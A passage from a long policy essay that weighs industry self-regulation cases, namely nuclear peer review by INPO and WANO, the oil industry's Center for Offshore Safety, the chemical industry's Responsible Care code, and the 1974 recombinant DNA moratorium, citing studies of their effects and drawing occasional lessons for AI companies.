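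The sales came too late to explain most of the long improvement. INPO's measure of the share of capacity that plants could supply had already risen by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997. Even if the sales added 10 points at half of the reactors, they would have raised the national average by only about 5 points.

The episode is also relevant to whether other industries could copy INPO, because the companies all remained members after they began competing with each other. But they were selling an identical product, and Hausman warns that her result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant.

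### What the averages miss

Most of these statistics count small failures, but the utilities founded INPO to prevent another large one. Since 1979, American reactors have run for a combined total of more than 4,000 years without a second meltdown. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in N trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3 in N. Here, that limit is about 1 in 1,300 a year for each reactor. With the 94 reactors now running, a rate just under the limit would still mean a meltdown about every 14 years. The record is good, but it is too short to prove that meltdowns have become as rare as the trends suggest.

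A low rate of small failures does not guarantee that a plant is safe. Of the 47 reactors that David and colleagues studied, the one with the lowest risk of unplanned shutdown before the Three Mile Island accident was the undamaged reactor at that plant, which had the same valve flaw as the damaged one. At the two older reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, the risk of unplanned shutdown fell by more than half between the late 1970s and 1986–91, but by 1996 both were on the NRC's watch list of problem plants. Senator Joseph Lieberman told a 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), that Connecticut's four reactors had gone from being among the best run in the industry to all being on the watch list and out of service.

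The most serious failure was at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose operators had caught the stuck valve in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

By then, INPO had been evaluating plants and circulating news of near-misses for two decades. Similar leaks had occurred at Oconee, Turkey Point and Salem in the United States and at Bugey in France. The owner of Davis-Besse knew about them but was not obliged to act, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*. INPO's system depends on companies wanting to learn from one another, and this company was not motivated enough to do so.

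The NRC did no better. In 2001 it asked at-risk plants to look for cracks by the end of the year, but then let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists reads the recommendations of the NRC's task force as an implicit admission that the agency had adequate rules but enforced them poorly.

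INPO responded in November 2002 with a formal report, in which it asked every utility to examine its own safety culture, meaning the priority that managers and staff give to safety in practice. It published principles for safety culture two years later, and the NRC added safety culture to its routine oversight. These were sensible changes, but INPO had already complained about safety culture at Peach Bottom in 1984.

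### Secret grades and a trusting regulator

In its chapter of the NRC's report, INPO defends its secrecy as necessary for frank conversations with plant staff. In *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Blandford and May (2012) say INPO has struck a good balance, since its ratings are private but the results of plant operations are public.

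The argument about frankness is persuasive but incomplete, because secrecy also makes INPO's judgement very hard for outsiders to check. Without the grades, independent researchers cannot find out whether plants rated 1 later have fewer serious events than plants rated 3, which is probably the most useful thing to learn about peer evaluation.

INPO has become more open with the NRC, if not with the public. When it finds something that a utility is legally required to report, it tells the utility first, and it commits to ensuring that the NRC learns of any violation the utility has failed to report. Robert Willard, INPO's head, admitted at a conference in March 2026 that INPO had not been very transparent with the regulator 13 years earlier (NRC transcript, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

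A different complaint is that the NRC relies too much on the industry to check itself. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a mid-1990s report by the watchdog group POGO, cites a finding by congressional auditors that plant operators were the first to identify all 16 significant events of 1993. The NRC replied that the companies are responsible for running their plants safely, and that it inspects a small part of their work as an independent check. People who work at a plant around the clock ought to notice problems before a visiting inspector does, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. The auditors also reported that the NRC planned to rely on the companies even more heavily, which is more worrying.

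The issue came up again at the 2026 conference, where Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, said the agency was considering ambitious changes to streamline its oversight because the industry had performed so well for so long. He added that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, who has worked for a utility and for INPO's international arm, recalled a plant planning to spend almost $1 million on work to answer inspectors' questions, even though the inspectors had found no violation. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's policy organisation, said plants would still receive plenty of scrutiny from their own staff and from INPO. King said the NRC could adjust if something unexpected happened.

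They may be right that some inspections are wasteful. But if INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, INPO's success is a poor reason for the NRC to reduce its oversight.

### What the oil industry built

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The government then suspended deepwater drilling for months, including by companies not involved in the accident. This gave the oil industry a shared crisis much like the one that had led to INPO.

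People from the nuclear industry thought their model could help offshore drilling. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal that a strong self-regulatory body would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the Deepwater Horizon accident. William Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, said the commission might propose such a body, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

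In its final report, in January 2011, the commission called for both an independent federal safety agency and a private institute that would develop, adopt and enforce standards of excellence. It also warned that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of the industry's technical standards, had compromised its credibility on safety by acting as the industry's main lobbyist. Two months later the API announced the Center for Offshore Safety, which it set up within its own organization.

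The Center's members agree to run a safety and environmental management system, a set of procedures for identifying hazards, controlling changes to equipment and training staff. They hire outside firms accredited by the Center to audit the system. The Center certifies companies that pass and publishes pooled figures on accidents. Federal rules have required offshore operators to have such a system since 2011 and to use accredited auditors since 2015, so much of the pressure to take part comes from the government.

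| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate non-profit body; does not lobby for nuclear power | Part of the API, which lobbies for the oil industry |
| Inspection | INPO's own inspectors and staff from rival companies watch crews at work | Auditing firms hired by the company check its management system |
| Sanction | Low grade in front of other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, suspension | Loss of a certificate |

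An auditor can establish that a drilling company has a procedure for testing a well and that crews follow it, but INPO's teams also try to judge whether a plant's crew is competent. The Center doesn't issue grades that chief executives could compare, and a company without a certificate can keep drilling unless the federal regulator objects. The sanction S in the earlier inequality is therefore close to zero, apart from what the government imposes.

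### Peer review across borders

Nuclear operators in other countries have copied INPO more faithfully. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to send peer teams to plants around the world. WANO has four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include companies in Canada, China and South Africa.

WANO did not prevent the 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by one of its members, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. On 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a 14-metre tsunami struck the plant, and three of its six reactors melted down. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences in response. WANO's reviews dealt mainly with how staff ran a plant, and hardly at all with whether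 the plant could survive a flood. After the disaster, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design, and committed to reviewing every plant at least every four years.

The peer teams had carefully examined the wrong part of the problem, and Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not make up for their mistake.

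Shared fate may also be weaker between countries than within one. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, another part of Blandford and May's study, observes that people outside the country where an accident happens commonly respond that they do not build their reactors that way. A company that believes a foreign accident is irrelevant to it has little reason to spend money on policing foreign operators. Yet an accident abroad can still harm a company, as it did German utilities when their government decided within months of Fukushima to close all their reactors.

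### Ellis's doubts

INPO's spokesman said in 2010 that other industries would have to see whether its methods worked for them. James Ellis, who ran INPO at the time, was more doubtful five years later. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a set of slides subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", lists what set the utilities apart:

- A single accident transformed the whole industry.
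- The utilities served different regions, so they competed less than most companies do, though Ellis noted that this was changing.
- They used essentially identical technology.
- They had no secrets or intellectual property to protect from one another.

A shared crisis is clearly not enough to produce strong self-regulation, since the oil industry also had a transforming accident and built something much weaker. Ellis himself attributes INPO's success partly to a strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory, but nobody gave the oil companies a similar ultimatum.

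By the time electricity markets opened and utilities began to compete more, they had been working together for almost two decades. Founding INPO might have been much harder if the companies had already been rivals.

Ellis also overstates how alike the plants were. David and colleagues describe a poorly standardised industry in which different firms designed and built the rest of the plant around each reactor, and plants with similar reactors had very different records. INPO coped with these differences because it mostly judges how people run a plant.

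Secrecy is the most serious obstacle to copying INPO. INPO tells its members not to use its information for competitive advantage, and they can easily comply because there is so little advantage to gain. It wants inspectors borrowed from one utility to bring home better maintenance routines from another. If an inspector took a drilling technique or a method of training AI models back to a competitor, the company that developed it would consider legal action.

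## The case that voluntary codes shelter the worst members: Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies, like the nuclear utilities, went through a disaster that discredited all of them. They responded with a long, detailed code called Responsible Care. But they hired no inspectors, and for most of the next 15 years members reported on their own progress. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which is impossible with INPO. Those comparisons are the main evidence that voluntary codes shelter the companies with the worst records.

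### From Bhopal to a code of practice

Responsible Care began in Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) recount in *Responsible Care* that in the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. It found that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their image of the whole chemical industry.

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, and a dozen members signed it publicly in 1983. Several others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster and of a poll that revealed wide distrust of the industry, the association made the commitment a condition of membership. Committees of company experts turned it into six codes of practice, and a panel of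 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, commented on the drafts.

In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade group there, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched its own version of Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. A handful of sulphuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. In both countries, Responsible Care was also intended partly to head off new laws.

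### What members promised, and who checked

American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, emergency planning with neighbours, and "product stewardship", meaning some responsibility for what suppliers and customers do with chemicals. They specified the procedures and staff a company should have, but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste and releases without giving a figure. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the best-known study of the programme, that a company could comply by redesigning its production, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

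Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form and sent it to the association. At first members had no deadline for carrying out the codes. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), until 1996 only the consultant who added up the answers for the whole membership knew how any individual company was doing. Until then, the association's leaders could not have pressured the worst performers, because they didn't know which companies those were.

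From 1994 a member could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to verify its management system. The company owned the team's report and decided who saw it. For example, the team would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but would not judge whether the plan would work. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In theory the association would revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

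In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested the programme's promises by telephoning 192 participating facilities. They asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies, which the programme required the facilities to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the facilities called, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information. Many of the industry's own employees were also unfamiliar with the programme. In the association's own 1995 survey, 35 per cent did not know what Responsible Care was.

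In the inequality from the first section, the chance of being caught (q) and the sanction (S) were both close to zero. Supporters thought the code could work anyway, through the kind of peer pressure that Rees describes at INPO. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where executives from careful companies could embarrass those from careless ones and engineers could swap methods. Responsible Care is therefore a fair test of how much such pressure achieves without inspections or sanctions.

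### Which companies joined

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Its members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

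A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox divided the weight of each chemical by the amount whose accidental release triggers emergency reporting under federal law:

toxic emissions = sum over 246 chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 2 = 12. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size, in the same line of business and the same year, would normally emit. The gap between a plant's actual and expected emissions is its relative emissions. The average across all of a company's plants indicates whether the company runs them more or less cleanly than other companies making similar things. A separate measure records whether the company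 is in a dirty line of business.

In 1990, companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier than their peers, were in a dirtier line of business, were larger, specialised in chemicals, or had names or brands familiar to business students in a survey. The table uses King and Lenox's coefficients to give a rough estimate of how much these characteristics mattered. Each row changes one characteristic of an otherwise average company by one standard deviation.

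| Company | Approximate chance of belonging in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Dirtier than its peers | 5% |
| Better known | 5% |
| In dirtier lines of business | 9% |
| Larger | 9% |

This is adverse selection, the part of the study that critics quote most readily. But a company's decision to join depended more on its size and line of business than on whether its plants were dirty by the standards of that business. Large companies in hazardous businesses have the most to lose from a bad reputation, so they had an honest reason to join as well as a dishonest one.

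Most of the companies enrolled in 1990 were already members of the association, and had joined it as a lobbying group before it had a code that could shelter them. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of whether the code attracted dirty companies. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, though the estimated difference is about half as large and only just distinguishable from zero. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving in response. The programme seems to have inherited most of its adverse selection from the trade association and then done nothing to screen anyone out.

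### How fast members improved

Free-riding should show up in how quickly companies clean up after they join. A simple comparison for 1990 to 1996 shows almost no difference between members and non-members. But members started out dirtier, and dirtier companies normally improve faster, because they have cheap fixes left to make and because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Once King and Lenox allowed for this, members were improving significantly more slowly than comparable non-members, though the gap was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation a year.

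They also compared the period after 1990 with the three years before it. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction in toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The gap is smaller when plants are the unit of comparison, with rises of 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did improve, but no more than companies that had made no commitment.

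King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped the environment mainly by directing attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme sheltered its members from that attention. Barnett and King later found that a chemical accident did less damage to other companies once the programme existed, so members seem to have got some of the protection they wanted without having to clean up any faster than non-members.

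The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence on who joined. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, to control for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Few companies changed status, so an effect in either direction would have been hard to detect. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, though they are more confident that it didn't make them better.

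Members may also have looked dirtier than they were, either because they reported their emissions more scrupulously than non-members or because they used fewer workers for the same output. Emissions tend to fall in jumps, when a company installs new equipment, and the main models explain less than 7 per cent of the variation in yearly improvement.

The codes also covered more than toxic emissions. Nash describes a study in which Howard and colleagues interviewed people at 16 medium-sized member companies. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the firms that carried their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Nearly all had more contact with their neighbours than before. Inside the plants, the companies ranged from "drifters", which wrote down what they were already doing, to "leaders", which committed senior managers and substantial money to the programme. Both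 kinds belonged to Responsible Care on the same terms, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox had not properly accounted for companies' reasons for joining. If companies join because their pollution is unusually hard to reduce, they will improve slowly with or without a code. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for circumstances that would push a company into the programme without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more inclined to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

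An early draft used data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple regression, membership was associated with about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee. Correcting for companies' reasons for joining reduced this to between 3 and 5 per cent, which was not significantly different from zero. Most of the gap was therefore due to which companies joined rather than to any effect of membership.

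The published version, from 2013, is harsher. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies over the same years, and estimates that belonging to the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, relative to an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution from all the plants together was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so that increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The estimate deserves some caution because it changed so much between versions. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and the most favourable end of the draft's range was a reduction of only 2 per cent.

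The draft also reports that membership did the most harm at cleaner plants, while some of the dirtiest ones may have improved a little. This fits badly with the idea that the programme sheltered its worst members. Perhaps advice and pressure from colleagues did influence the companies that were obviously behind, while the respectable ones used the programme as an excuse to relax.

On accidents, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite conclusion. Their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had more of them, 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12 elsewhere. But members' plants also differed from the others in size and in how hazardous they were. To separate the programme's effect from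 the effect of who joined, the study used the share of a company's pollution that federal law was going to force it to cut anyway. Joining meant less extra work for a company with a high share, and there is little reason for that share to affect accidents directly. By this estimate, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without Responsible Care and had 1.32 with it, a fall of 69 per cent.

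That figure is probably too large. It only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, and a related estimate is impossible. The model predicts that, without the programme, accidents connected with the codes or with chemical processes would occur at a rate of 6.70 per 100 plants, but these are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot exceed the total of 4.31. A second method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 per cent. This seems more believable. At $26 million of property damage per accident, it would still save about $180 million a year.

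If both findings are right, the same unenforced code succeeded in preventing accidents but failed to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much the company gained from each. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and raises its insurance and legal costs, and workers have good reason to help prevent one. Prevention also depends largely on the attention of senior managers, and a chief executive who must sign a yearly safety report and then meet other chief executives is more likely to give it. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and for several of the chemicals no regulation made that investment pay.

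The gain from breaking the rule, G in the earlier inequality, was small for safety and large for pollution. A code without sanctions can remind companies to do what is already in their interest. By the same logic, AI companies would probably follow a voluntary rule about protecting their models from theft more faithfully than one that mainly benefits other people.

Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. The early members may have made all the easy gains, or the rest of the industry may have caught up. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency introduced a standard for preventing accidents in chemical processes, which applied to members and non-members alike.

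### The arrival of outside auditors

The industry's defenders had little evidence of their own at first. After the early findings became public, a manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the company believed in the programme's goals, but the manager could not give specifics on how it complied (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

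The association had been tightening the rules for several years. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out all the codes, and began reporting laggards to a committee of its board. Staff and board members urged these companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and circulate the ranking among them, similar to what INPO does at its annual dinner.

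Customers pushed in the same direction. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted the association's way of checking members and wanted an independent audit.

In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and must renew their certificates every three years. A company can be certified under Responsible Care's own management system or under a combination of Responsible Care and ISO 14001.

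Critics had asked for this reform, and because it began on a known date, economists could measure its effect. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years.

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions.
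- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same period. They found no significant effect on accidents.

Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a moderate improvement. The first study is less likely to have missed one, because plants emit toxic chemicals every year. The most likely explanation for its result is that the auditors certify a company's management practices, and a company can have excellent practices on paper while emitting as much as before. The oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, described in the previous section, relies on the same kind of audit.

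The industry now defends Responsible Care by citing safety results. 3E, a trade source, reports that members of the American Chemistry Council are three times safer than other chemical companies and credits the code. The council has made similar claims in a press release, *Responsible Care® Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance*. Members may well be safer, but a simple comparison can't separate the code's effect from what large, well-funded companies would have done without it. The raw accident figures that counted against members had the same weakness.

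### Canada's earlier and more open version

Canadian members had outside checks a decade before American members did. A company had three years after joining to carry out the 152 elements of the Canadian codes, and from 1994 a team visited to verify that it had. The team included industry experts, a representative of the outside advisory panel and somebody who lived near the plant. It interviewed staff, suppliers, customers and neighbours, and returned every three years. The association also collected members' emissions figures, which by 1999 covered 599 substances at 160 sites, but published only totals for the membership.

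Peer pressure was easier to apply in Canada, partly because the association had only about 70 members. Their chief executives met every quarter in six regional groups to compare progress. Large companies showed smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some initial worries about helping competitors. The association doubled its fees to pay for all this.

Canadian members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues give Responsible Care part of the credit, mainly for ensuring that all members made cuts, not only the leaders. But in the same period the government introduced compulsory reporting, its own voluntary programme and legal limits on some substances. The association's members also made more than 90 per cent of Canada's chemicals, so there were few outsiders to compare them with. These results are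 encouraging, but they don't prove that earlier verification solved the problem.

Verification had limits there too. The teams mostly checked that a company had a sound management system and was committed to improving it, and they were not licensed auditors. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty yet imposed under Canada's federal environmental law. Environmental and labour critics worried more about how the code was used politically. The association had once said that voluntary programmes need the backing of a government willing to regulate, but it increasingly used Responsible Care as an argument against regulating its members, and lobbied against giving the federal government stronger powers over toxic chemicals. Fear of regulation had been a major reason for creating the code, so if the code removed that fear, companies would have less reason to keep it.

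### Expulsion

In the early 2000s, the American council said it had never expelled a member. No later expulsion is well known, and the most public demand for one failed. In 2012, 21 state legislators from ten states urged the council to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's main makers of brominated flame retardants. According to an article relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the legislators accused the three companies of violating Responsible Care by using deceptive tactics to defeat state laws.

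The council's president, Cal Dooley, answered that the council did not lobby state legislatures on the companies' behalf over flame retardants. Safer States replied in *The chemical industry can't be straight with us* that a council spokesman had publicly opposed a ban on one such chemical in Washington State that same year. A decade later, Albemarle and ICL still belonged to the council's flame-retardant group, according to the group's member list in comments to a California agency (American Chemistry Council, 2022). In June 2026 the council approved an ICL executive for a term on its board, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC expands board leadership, adds new manufacturing and supply chain members*.

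The programme itself is doing well. Charlotte Bertrand, a senior director at the council, told Congress that it represented more than 150 companies, which had shown their commitment through Responsible Care for over 37 years. The Canadian association did ask one company to leave, for neglecting its duty to consult the public. But Canadian officials were reluctant to expel a company for breaking the law, because they would lose their influence over it while its accidents would still harm the whole industry's reputation. Companies that suffer for one another's accidents therefore have a reason to keep bad members in a code as well as to set one up.

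The trade association for chemical distributors has been much less hesitant to discipline its members than the manufacturers' association. It adopted a code in 1991 and soon suspended several members for missing the first reporting deadline. It terminated three memberships in 1995, when companies refused to send their policies to an outside verifier, and nine more after it introduced compulsory on-site inspections in 1998. It has kept the names of these companies secret.

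Nash traces this severity to the manufacturers. Responsible Care required them to audit their distributors, who grew tired of facing a different inspection from every supplier and asked for a single strict one. Some manufacturers wanted more than this, and 18 were paying for reports on how a distributor's staff unloaded trucks, whereas an ordinary audit only confirmed that a written procedure existed. A distributor that did badly could lose its suppliers. Manufacturers had no such hold over one another, because rivals seldom have business with each other that they could threaten to withdraw.

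## The case that a field can stop itself: the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

Unlike the utilities and the chemical companies, the molecular biologists slowed their own work. In July 1974 eleven of them, all Americans, asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and by most accounts everyone did. There had been no accident, and the eleven had no inspectors or power to punish anyone. People who think a whole field can slow down together therefore rely heavily on this case.

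Scientists usually put recombinant (spliced) DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA every time it divides. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or cancer.

### When one laboratory stopped alone

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and saw no real danger, but after talking to colleagues he gave up the experiment. In 1972 Mertz helped find a much easier way of joining DNA. She might have used it to become the first person to clone a gene, but when asked at a conference whether she had tried, she said she had sterilised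 the molecules instead.

Other researchers then used the method. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned bacterial genes in the spring of 1973. By October they had cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who had not told Berg about it. Researchers also began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Some of them, according to Time's *Doomsday*, wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg's laboratory had lost its lead by stopping alone, and it had not prevented the experiment.

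Scientists began to give warnings as a group in 1973. In January Berg and others held a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In June Boyer described the new cloning method at another conference, where the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. *Science* published their letter, signed by the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974 and decided to call for a pause.

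### What the Berg letter covered

In their letter of 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain did not already have, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
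- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. All other recombinant work could continue. The signatories set no expiry date for the moratorium, but they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

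The signatories kept the list short partly for tactical reasons. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes David Baltimore's explanation that the committee expected colleagues to accept the first two types of experiment without much thought. Baltimore said the argument about animal DNA was more convoluted, and the whole statement would have been harder to accept if the committee had taken a strong position on it.

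### From a pause to a rulebook

The meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They argued for three days without agreeing. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if an experiment hurt anyone, and Berg thought this changed the outcome dramatically. The organisers had expected to lose a vote and tried to avoid one, but participants insisted, and no more than five or six people voted against any part of the statement. Cohen, who voted against it, later complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

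The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) ended the moratorium and replaced it with two kinds of barrier, which were to become stricter as the estimated risk rose. Physical containment ranged from a ban on eating in the laboratory to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to spread outside the laboratory.

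| Experiment | July 1974 letter | Asilomar statement |
|---|---|---|
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer | Still defer |
| Making disease-causing bacteria resistant to more antibiotics | Defer | Moderate or high containment |
| Joining animal virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate containment, mostly with weakened bacteria |
| Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Consider carefully | Moderate containment with weakened bacteria |
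| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Not listed separately | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product | Not listed | Defer |

For mammal genes, the rules that ended the moratorium were stricter than the moratorium, because they required weakened bacteria that did not exist yet. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the Berg letter but soon turned against it. He recalled waiting about two years to start the experiments he wanted to do, and much of that delay came after the moratorium had officially ended.

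NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH relaxed the rules from January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, and passed much of the work of enforcing them to universities and other research institutions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Grace found that by 2015 they placed few limits on this research. (The weakened bacteria turned out to be less feeble than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later showed that they could survive on nutrients from broken-open wild *E. coli*.)

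### Whether everyone really stopped

Grace and the National Library of Medicine say that all scientists observed the moratorium. The library gives no evidence for this, and Grace relies on later recollections by Berg and Singer, who both helped organise Asilomar. Nobody inspected laboratories or kept a register of experiments, so it is hard to see how anyone could have known that every scientist complied.

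Some indirect evidence suggests that they were right. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a Distillations history of Berg's part in the affair, reports that Baltimore set aside his own polio studies. Watson complained bitterly about the wait, and he would have had less reason to complain if he had been breaking the pause. The scientists also quarrelled openly over credit, and by 1976 activists and reporters were watching them closely, yet no accusation that a particular laboratory broke the pause has become well known.

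But violations would have been hard to detect. Because the pause lasted only seven months, a laboratory could have quietly done a forbidden experiment and published it once the rules allowed. Most laboratories probably complied, especially since they had plenty of other recombinant work to do, but nobody can show that all of them did.

### Breaches of the 1976 guidelines

The first well-known breach happened at UCSF, where researchers were racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, began cloning the rat insulin gene with the plasmid pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know that he needed both the approval and the certification.

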